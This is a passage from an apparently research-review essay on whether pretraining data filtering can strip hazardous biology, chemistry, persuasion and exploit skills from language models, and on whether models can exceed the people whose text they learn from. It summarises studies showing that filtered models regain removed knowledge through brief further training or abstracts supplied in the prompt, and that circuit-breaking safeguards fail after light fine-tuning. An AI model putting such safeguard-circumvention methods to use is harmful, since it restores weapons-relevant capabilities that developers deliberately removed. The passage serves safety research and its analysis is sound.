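Step 4 involves a trade-off between missing target documents and removing harmless ones. Recall is the share of target documents that a filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are on the target topic. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 98% recall and 44% precision for this classifier. Out of 1,000 target documents, it would catch 980 and miss 20. It would flag about 2,230 documents in all (980 / 0.44), so about 1,250 harmless ones would be removed too. Raising the threshold would keep some of those harmless documents but let more of the target text through.

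### Models that never read the biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained base models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One filter removed every document that contained two or more of the listed terms. Another did the same for most of training, but in the last stage, of 50 billion tokens, it kept such documents if the classifier labeled them harmless.

Someone who knew no biology could get 46% of WMDP's biology questions right by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately, without showing it the four options together.

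| Training text | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword filter, with classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version they kept at least half of their margin over guessing, perhaps because they could still use clues in the options. General knowledge barely declined, although the stronger filter removed more than 8% of the documents.

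So these facts came from the text that the filter removed. Both the imitation argument and the raw-material view predict this. The experiment can't distinguish between them, because it tested only knowledge and the models weren't trained with reinforcement learning.

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further on the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens from the papers that experts had used to write the WMDP questions. The filtered models improved but still scored below the original unfiltered model. Safeguards added after pretraining are much weaker. Circuit breaking, for example, scrambles how a model processes a chosen topic internally, and it stopped working after a small amount of further training, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A model with that safeguard still has the knowledge and only has to regain access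 to it, whereas a filtered model has to learn it.

The attack used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text the models had already been trained on, and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble getting the text than training on it. WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together, and they are only a fairly harmless substitute for hazardous material.

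The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. The researchers had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the marked papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, but none of the defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

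That is a problem for relying on filtering alone, since many models can now search the web. However, the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test mostly shows that the filtered models could still read about biology. Finding the right paper and noticing that it contains a mistake are harder. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. They know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

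### Removing single words, and the effect of size

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a few sentences teach the unwanted skill, and it misses such sentences in documents about something else. GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English pages, picked up some French from phrases quoted in those pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tried filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and aimed to remove it while keeping biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank replaced each medical token.

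Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the filtered model's training computing if they had removed whole documents, and less than 1/7,000 if they had replaced tokens with blanks. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

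When asked health questions, the same models used medical words but made false claims like "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". An unfiltered model of the same size gave far more correct answers, so it had learned facts from medical text as well as style. This is evidence against the form-only view, at least for factual knowledge.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging. But the figure of 7,000 compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, though more slowly than unfiltered ones. A large filtered model can therefore trail its unfiltered counterpart by more than a small one does and still predict medical text better than the small filtered model.

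Documents that a filter misses may also matter more in larger models. A filter with 98% recall makes a fact about 50 times rarer in the training text. Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer facts. At the rate they measured (30^1.15 ≈ 50), a model 30 times larger could learn from the missed documents what the smaller model learned from the full text. They measured that rate on much smaller models and random facts, so 30 is only a rough guide. O'Brien also writes that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" and then fail as models become more capable. Rathi and Radford say that very large models might learn from the few examples that slip through, though their own trend stops at 1.8 billion parameters.

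Filtering also depends heavily on good labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. One response is to keep the text but confine what the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues set aside a small part of a network, let text labelled as biology change only that part, and deleted it after training. What the model learned from unlabelled biology text also tended to end up in that part, so labelling errors did less damage than with a filter. However, the model learned general knowledge about 6% more slowly.

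A later version of the idea gives each dangerous subject its own removable part of the model, so a developer can keep that part for a trusted laboratory and delete it for everyone else. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that deleting a part worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products.

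### From stand-ins to chemistry

Of these experiments, only one removed text about chemical weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, worked at Anthropic and filtered out harmful information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

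(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology questions did not drop significantly. This is the best sign so far that a developer can remove some weapons-related text without damaging a model's general chemistry. But the unfiltered model knew very little about the subject, and Chen and colleagues give no separate result for chemistry.

They also found that the classifier that best recognised harmful documents in a test set written by AI models did not help when they added it as a second check on real training text. Adding it slightly raised the model's score on the harmful questions. The test documents were probably too unlike real web pages.

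Today's models appear to have learned much more. Reflection AI measured scores of 58.6% to 78.2% on WMDP's chemistry questions. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + 0.25 × (1 − k). On that assumption, these models can answer between 45% and 71% of the questions without guessing. Clues in the options could make the true figures lower, as they did in biology.

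Even a perfect filter wouldn't bring such scores down to 25%, because 130 of the 412 chemistry questions in the original set are about general knowledge. A model that knew all of those and guessed the rest would score (130 + 282 × 0.25) / 412, or about 49%. A developer who filtered out hazardous chemistry and got a score near 50% couldn't tell from that alone whether the filter had failed, so it would help to score the general and specialised questions separately.

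ChemBench has more than 2,700 questions covering chemistry as a whole, which a filter should leave intact. When Adrian Mirza and colleagues introduced it, the best models outscored the best human chemists in their study on average, though the models still failed some basic tasks. Those models are about two years old, so the result probably understates how well current models would do. A developer could run ChemBench before and after filtering to see how much useful chemistry was lost.

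How well the biology results apply to hazardous chemistry depends on how separate it is from the rest of chemistry. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can work well for a whole field of science but not for narrower topics within one. Hazardous chemistry looks more like a narrow topic. Its facts are precise and rare, like those that O'Brien and colleagues removed. But dangerous compounds follow the same rules as harmless ones, and a developer will want to keep the text that teaches those rules.

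OpenAI said it filtered harmful content from the pretraining data of its open model gpt-oss, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Casper and colleagues cite a study by Eric Wallace and others that found the filtering ineffective. OpenAI hasn't published how much text it removed, so it is hard to know whether the method failed or the company applied it too lightly. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies could do this kind of research but "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

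### Working out what is missing

A model might infer a missing fact from harmless text. Suppose a filter removed every mention of the boiling point of 1-propanol, an alcohol with three carbon atoms. Ethanol has two carbon atoms and boils at 78 °C, and 1-butanol has four and boils at 118 °C. A model that has learned the trend could take the midpoint, 98 °C, which is close to the true figure of 97 °C. But it couldn't infer from any trend who first made 1-propanol, or when.

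Johannes Treutlein and colleagues found in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) that models can make this kind of inference during training. They trained a model further on only the distances between known cities and one unnamed city. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer other questions about it. In other experiments, models that had seen only the results of single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

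The Paris result is less worrying for filtering than it first appears, because the model already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to connect the new name to it. A filter for hazardous chemistry would also remove the equivalent of that background knowledge. The boiling-point example is closer to the real danger because the model calculates something it has never read.

Shilov and colleagues provide a little evidence about how much a model learns about a subject from neighbouring ones. They trained one model with biology articles filtered out of Wikipedia, and another with medicine, chemistry and environment articles removed as well. They then retrained both on biology until they matched a model trained on unfiltered data. This took 85 million tokens for the first model and 92 million for the second, so the neighbouring articles had helped the first model only modestly. But the models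 had just 254 million parameters, and larger models seem to be better at this kind of inference.

A higher score doesn't always mean that a model has reconstructed a fact. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology to the training text, hoping to make filtered models harder to retrain. This often raised those models' scores instead. They suspect that training on any text that uses the language of biology helped the models spot clues in the questions.

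Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from text that has passed a filter. The filtering experiments may also understate the risk from current products, because their models answered without reasoning first. Today's leading models can reason at length and could combine several trends, as the boiling-point example combines two numbers. A developer could check this by giving a filtered model the same reasoning training as a finished product and then asking it about the facts the filter removed.

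### Why persuasion and programming are harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text, but fails for tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere. They were trying to explain why other researchers had disappointing results from filtering out toxic language, which made some models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. Being rude takes no special knowledge, and a model that has never seen abuse may have more trouble recognising it.

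Persuasion is closer to toxicity than to virology in this respect, because people argue in every kind of document and in ordinary words. No list of 6,000 terms would separate persuasive documents from the rest. A filter that caught most of them would remove so much text that the model would probably struggle to write ordinary English. The model would also lose many of the facts that persuasive conversations with AI seem to depend on.

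A filter could find most write-ups of software attacks, because they use distinctive terms, but it would leave in the ordinary code that teaches the programming skill behind an attack. Anthropic also tested a removable part for cybersecurity, and deleting it had about the same effect as never training on security text. But the test measured how well the models predicted security writing. A model could get much worse at that by losing the vocabulary and the details of famous flaws, and still be able to find a mistake in a program it had never seen. Anthropic also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

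Practice widens the difference between software and chemistry. A model that loses its knowledge of exploits but can still program could regain some of its skill at exploitation through reinforcement learning. In chemistry, it would need a laboratory to learn by trial and error what the missing documents said. The effect of filtering should therefore last longer in chemistry, even if filtering removes the same share of knowledge in both subjects.

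### Knowledge that was never in the text

Much of what a chemist knows is tacit, so text doesn't contain it, whether filtered or not. This is probably the main limit on what a model can learn about laboratory work from prediction, though it is less strict than people once thought. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Troubleshooting is a skill people learn at the bench, so either scientists write down more of it than they seem to, or a model can work it out from what they do write.

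Answering a question about a failed experiment is still different from getting the experiment to work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked on their own in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled work with viruses, and included keeping human cells alive and assembling pieces of DNA. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones.

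The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

The trial is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people finished that they could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People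 with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Some results fit the idea that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

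Other results don't fit. Growing cells was expected to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded. The AI models did worst at assembling DNA, which requires a lot of planning on paper, and they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. These were mistakes in written knowledge and reasoning, so better models could correct them without learning how laboratory work feels. Some participants with AI also made little use of it, and four in ten never showed it a picture, although heavier users were no more successful at growing cells.

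The models are now old. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, among others, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end, in the summer of 2025. The models' safety filters were switched off, so refusals by those filters do not explain the weak effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for newer systems.

### What has changed since the trial

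Newer evidence shows much larger effects on work done at a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. Earlier studies of planning, with models such as GPT-4, had found at most a slight benefit. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that need both biology and programming, the leading models matched or exceeded human experts.

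These results make it more likely that laboratory work, rather than written knowledge, is what still holds novices back. They don't show how today's models would have done in Hong and colleagues' trial, and neither does Reflection AI's small planning trial. The company concluded that neither Beam nor another model, Kimi K3, gave novices material help, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that several other developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

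A model can also make up for gaps in its training text by learning from new experiments. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve the efficiency of a standard laboratory method over several rounds of real experiments, using the results of each round to propose changes for the next. People acquire much of their tacit knowledge this way. The example also fits the raw-material view, since the results were not in GPT-5's training text.

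Robots may also weaken the limit. *ABC-Bench* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot used to join pieces of DNA. Manual skill matters less when a machine does the pipetting, and the remaining work is mostly programming and published science, which models learn well from text. But this was a single, routine laboratory task. Chemistry often requires someone to notice that a mixture has changed colour or is heating too fast, and written instructions can deal with such changes only if their author anticipated them.

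## Whether a predictor can exceed the people it learned from

Training text is limited by the skill of the people who wrote it, as well as by what it leaves out. Many people conclude that a model trained to imitate human writing can never do better than the humans. If so, prediction alone could make a model at most about as dangerous as the most skilled propagandists, hackers and chemists in its training text. Any greater skill would have to come from reinforcement learning or some other kind of practice.

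### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected this conclusion in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that a predictor sometimes needs more intelligence than the writer. One of his examples is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person making the list can choose 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8633, 89, 97". A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a reasonable time.

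Yudkowsky didn't expect language models to manage this either. He argued that the training penalty keeps falling as a model gets better at factoring, long after the model has passed the skill of whoever wrote the list. Ordinary text contains milder cases. Scientists writing a results section only have to report what they measured, while a predictor has to work out what they would find. An author may spend days on an essay, but a model predicting it gets a fixed amount of computation for each token.

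He made a similar point about mistakes. A chess player can overlook a threat without any effort, but to predict which threats the player will overlook, it helps to see the threats and know what the player tends to miss. Yudkowsky compared such a predictor to an actress, who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. Karvonen's chess models partly fit this description, since they played below their ability when a game looked like the work of weak players.

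Yudkowsky concluded from this that predicting internet text is harder than being a human. He added that it would be surprising if models trained to do it ended up thinking the way humans do.

### What a difficult task leaves open

A commenter on the post agreed that the task doesn't limit a model to human ability, but thought we can infer little from this about what any actual model learns. Human brains also spend much of their effort predicting what the senses will register next, and doing that perfectly would require understanding almost everything observable. Neither brains nor language models come close. Both have limited resources and use them where they improve predictions most. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and we can't judge how clever they are from the difficulty of that task.

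The same objection applies to mistakes. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger one and writes 52 − 38 = 26. A model can predict the 26 by learning the pupil's rule, without computing the correct answer, 14. The commenter argued that reproducing the faulty process is often the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake. But predicting exactly which random slips a person will make would take far more knowledge and computation than any realistic model has.

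Another comment imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. But a program that ignores the encrypted message and plays at random still wins a third of its games, which takes no skill. Judging a model's skill therefore requires knowing how well it does the task and which parts it has learned, not just how hard the task is to do perfectly. Gu and colleagues' small models, for example, never learned the rare biographies in their training text.

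In the discussion, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering people who think a model cannot exceed its sources by imitating them. His critics agreed that it can, but differed with him over whether the difficulty of the task is a useful guide to how capable models will become. The critics have the better argument on that point.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, asked more specifically whether a model does its most useful thinking in the internal computation that predicts a person's words or in the predicted words themselves. For example, someone who wants to know how a news story will turn out could ask a model for the outcome directly, or have it predict the words of a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying people's reasoning steps, which work for the model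 for the same reason they work for people.

Christiano thought direct prediction had the advantage of using patterns in news stories that people don't know about, but copying human steps seemed to him the most useful approach for most economically valuable work. A model that predicted almost perfectly would gain little from copying the human steps. He expected AI to transform the world well before it reached that point, so researchers have to find out by experiment which method works better for the models that matter.

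The answer affects what kind of dangerous skill to expect. A model that attacks software by predicting how a security researcher would reason will mostly use steps that researchers write down, though it could still outdo any one of them by working faster or knowing more specialities. A model that has learned to analyse programs in order to predict them might use methods that no researcher has thought of. Claude's method of counting characters before a line break seems to be of this second kind, because it involves rotating a curve in six dimensions, which people who write about line breaks don't describe.

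### When the likeliest answer beats every expert

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out a simple case mathematically. They use the word transcendence for a model that scores higher on average than the best of the experts who produced its training data. In their set-up, *k* experts answer questions, and each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. A model with unlimited data gets the lowest possible cross-entropy loss by matching the experts' average:

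model's P(answer | question) = (1/k) × Σ P(answer | question, expert i)

If the model samples its answers from these probabilities at a temperature of 1.0, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. So a perfect imitator of this kind can't score higher on average than the best expert, however many experts it learned from.

A lower temperature can change the result. Suppose each expert gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks at random from four wrong answers, each with probability 0.1. The right answer is then the most likely one for every question, so a model that always chooses the most likely answer scores 100%. If the experts instead share a misconception, and each gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4, a model that always chooses the most likely answer scores zero.

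| How the model chooses | Mistakes scattered | Mistake shared |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| Always the most likely answer | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can beat the best expert at some low temperature if and only if it would also do so by always choosing the most likely answer. A model trained on a single expert can outperform that person if they know the right answers but sometimes respond at random, because the random responses are spread across the possible answers, leaving the right one most likely.

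All of this is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. The theorem is about the answers a model gives when it imitates its sources faithfully, while he was writing about what the model might need to know to imitate them. A perfect predictor of amateur chess could understand the game better than any amateur and still play like one when sampled at a temperature of 1.0.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter chess models on records from a Lichess collection of about a billion games. They gave one model only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models saw the moves and result of each game, but not the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

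At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, so the first model was about 500 points above the best players it learned from. At a temperature of 1.0 the gain disappeared, as the theory predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a minority of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than five points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and if different players blunder in different ways, picking the most common move avoids most of the blunders.

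The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its training games were less varied. In positions common enough to compare, stronger players chose moves more like one another's, so there were fewer individual mistakes for a vote to cancel. They describe a player rated 1000 as similar to one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but say the same comparison doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000.

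Network size may be part of the explanation. Karvonen's larger model also had 50 million parameters and learned from games with an average rating of 1690. It scored 69.6% of the points against a program rated about 1300, which corresponds to a rating of roughly 1450. So a network this small may play at about that level whether it learns from weak players or stronger ones. Training a larger model on games by players rated up to 1500 would help separate the two explanations.

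In any case, a rating of 1500 is ordinary play. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their result as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Removing mistakes lets a model play the best moves its sources already tended to play, but it doesn't let the model find a good move that almost none of them would consider.

### Asking for a win

A prompt can also lift a model above its sources, according to another comment on Yudkowsky's post, because texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If a model has trained on chess records that name the winner first, a user can begin a record with the statement that White won and let the model supply White's moves. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a move in such a record is proportional to:

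P(move) × P(White wins | move)

Suppose 30% of White players choose a strong move that wins 60% of the time, and the other 70% choose a weaker one that wins 40% of the time. Among the games White won, the strong move's share is 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 39%. The gain is modest, but it recurs at every turn, and lowering the temperature after enough of these gains could make the better move the most likely. The commenter thought a good enough predictor could reach superhuman play this way.

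Other participants were doubtful, because a model trained only on human games can learn what winning looks like only from those games. One expected Stockfish, which is built to win rather than predict people, to easily beat any such model. The method also depends on the text recording who succeeded. Exploit write-ups usually make clear that the attack worked, so a prompt that presents an exploit as working could favour sound methods, but propaganda rarely comes with a measurement of how many readers it convinced.

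### Voting, choosing and combining

Zhang and colleagues assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but people tend to write about what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and describes three ways a model can outperform each of its sources. The first, skill denoising, is the vote just described.

In skill selection, a model relies on different people for different subjects. Suppose a chemist and a programmer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, both score 60%. If each writes half of the text in each field, a model that imitates them at a temperature of 1.0 also scores 60%. But if each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, in both fields at the same temperature.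 It beats both people on the whole test because it learned chemistry mostly from the chemist and programming mostly from the programmer.

Selection can also overcome a shared mistake if the people who know better write enough about the subject. Stephanie Lin and her colleagues chose questions whose most common answer online is wrong, so a simple vote would pick the wrong answer. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful professor made many more of them truthful, apparently through selection.

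In skill generalization, a model combines knowledge that no one person holds in full. One person may know which town an inventor was born in, and another may know which river runs through that town. A model that has learned from both could name the river in the inventor's birthplace, although neither person could.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three with an invented world. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the people and places with fictional ones so that a model could not already know the answers. They then trained the model on short paragraphs written by simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs.

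Voting worked well when there were many experts. With 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, a model that always chose its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. If 20 experts agree on the truth and the other 80 split among different false answers, the truth can still get the most votes. When the model instead sampled its answers at a temperature of 1.0, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own 20%.

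Selection also worked when each expert knew even less. The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and tried experts who each knew 10% or 1% of the facts. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to subjects they knew.

Combining facts was much harder. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same expert. They then tested whether it could combine two facts when no single expert knew both. It was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. It had learned nearly all of the single facts, so it failed mainly at combining them in one step.

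When the model could write down the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose above 60%. Writing it down splits the problem into two easier ones, each of which some expert could have answered. This bears on Christiano's question because the model did better by following the steps a person would write than by predicting the answer directly. However, the model was small, and modern training gives models far more practice at reasoning in steps.

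### Which routes could improve the three dangerous skills

These experiments tested facts and chess moves, so applying their results to persuasion, software exploitation and hazardous chemistry takes some guesswork. Voting requires training text in which many people attempt the same task and make different mistakes, while selection requires text by specialists who write mainly about their speciality.

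Voting probably helps least with persuasion. Most questions about how to change someone's mind have no single right answer, and the most common argument isn't necessarily the most convincing. If writers share a false idea of what persuades people, a model that chooses the most likely words will repeat it. Lowering the temperature would remove clumsy sentences and factual slips, which may help a little, but it could also make every argument sound the same.

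Selection suits persuasion much better. A debater might know ten political issues well, while a model can draw on economists for taxes, doctors for hospitals and farmers for subsidies. In the debating experiments, the AI's lead correlated with the number of checkable claims it made, and when researchers slowed it to human speed, it only tied with coached debaters. Both results are what one might expect from a system with unusually broad knowledge and ordinary rhetorical skill. Combination could also help, for example by putting an economist's facts into the kind of story an advertiser would tell. But the model can't learn from the text which of its new combinations will change minds.

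In software, voting should help with small steps. Programmers mistype and forget details in different ways, and the correct version of a common piece of code is often the most frequent. But some bugs are common too, because programmers copy them from each other or make the same mistake. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that code models reproduced real one-line bugs far more often than the fixes, and voting makes that problem worse.

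Selection and combination matter more for serious attacks. Specialists in browsers, operating systems and cryptography each write mostly about their own field, and few people master all three. A model that learned from all of them could apply a technique from one field to a flaw in another. Mythos Preview's exploit for a V8 flaw, which used a route with no public write-up, may have been such a combination, though the model had also been through post-training. A computer can check whether a combination works, so a user can discard the failures, and reinforcement learning can make the successes more frequent.

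Hundreds of textbooks give the boiling point of ethanol, so a misprint in one of them does no harm, but a specialised chemical fact may appear in only a few documents. Suppose three documents give a value, each is right with probability 0.6, and no two make the same mistake. A model that chooses the most common value, or picks one at random when all three differ, will be right about 74% of the time. That is better than relying on one document, but much less reliable than drawing on a large number of sources. If only one document gives the value, the model has no other source to compare it with and learns any error it contains.

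Chemists mostly write about what they know, so selection could give a model broader knowledge than any one chemist has. Combination is the main worry for data filtering, since a model might join harmless facts from different fields to reconstruct something that a filter removed. Abreu and colleagues' results suggest that small models combine facts poorly in one step and much better when they can reason in writing. None of the three routes supplies tacit knowledge that nobody wrote down and that a model can't infer from what people did write.

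### Programming for a model from 1930

All three routes start from a skill that some person already has. Abreu and colleagues note that the three routes leave out skill discovery, in which a model would acquire an ability that none of the people who wrote its training text had. Researchers can look for skill discovery by training a model only on text from before a skill existed, then testing it for that skill.

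The largest such experiment so far is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a test of whether models of this kind could write programs in Python, a language that appeared decades after their training text ends. Each prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked.

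The old-text models solved some problems, and larger ones did slightly better, but all were far behind models of the same design trained on the modern web. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by copying the encoder and changing one plus sign to a minus.

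Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, but say the ability is still far from notable. People had written about ciphers and subtraction long before 1931, so the model was applying an old idea in a new notation, which is closer to combining skills than to discovering one. The text also didn't help it with most of what programming involves, such as planning a long sequence of instructions for a machine.

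Talkie's weak results may understate what a better model could do after training on the same authors. All its text came from paper, and scanning software had badly garbled some of it. In controlled tests, training on raw scans was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Even so, Talkie came close to its "modern twin", a model of the same design trained on web text, in basic language and arithmetic. It was further behind on general knowledge, but the gap shrank by about half when the developers removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered.

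The date limit on Talkie's training text is also imperfect. An early version correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as US president in 1936, and the final version can state some details of the Second World War. Modern introductions to old books and wrongly dated documents can bring in such facts. These sources are unlikely to have taught it Python, but they make any surprising success harder to interpret.

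In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their text more strictly and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on books and records up to 1913. The model answered 43.3% of easier school science questions correctly, compared with 55.8% for Talkie and 77.4% for a smaller model trained on modern text. Models this weak are a poor test of discovery, because people who make discoveries usually start by mastering what is already known.

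### Teaching the old model to repair software

In *talkie-1930-coder*, a follow-up to the Talkie experiment, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned Talkie on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems, then tested whether it could fix real bugs. It fixed an average of 4.48% of 446 bugs, or about 20. After the same fine-tuning, the modern twin fixed 5.75%, or about 26. The difference is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

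A model pretrained on books from before the computer learned to repair a few modern programs, and an otherwise identical model pretrained on the web did only slightly better. This favours the view that much of the preparation for a technical skill is general and can come from text on other subjects. But the fine-tuning records already contained the skill, and both models learned it by imitation. Both scores are also very low, since good base models can fix more than a third of such bugs on a first attempt. The two models may have been too small, or had too little relevant text, for differences in their pretraining to show.

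The reverse comparison gives a clearer result: Talkie was much better than its modern twin at predicting writers from the period it was trained on. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions that a model has to answer as a particular kind of writer between 1831 and 1930 would have, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. They checked whether models gave a genuine answer from the period a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that required filling in missing text, Talkie chose correctly 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the twin, which had the same design and the same amount of training computation.

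Historical models lost this lead when they had to write answers freely, and could not compete with commercial models. The commercial models are much larger and have had extensive post-training, and their training text probably includes many old books. Underwood and colleagues also found that reasoning models could usually recognise that their own poor answers were worse when they saw them beside better ones. A score based on probabilities mainly measures this ability to recognise good work, which is different from the ability to produce it.

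Of the three dangerous skills, only software exploitation allows a test as clean as the one on Python. People were writing propaganda and chemistry textbooks long before 1931, so a historical model that was good at persuasion or chemistry could have learned the skill from those texts.

### Whether a model could make a discovery

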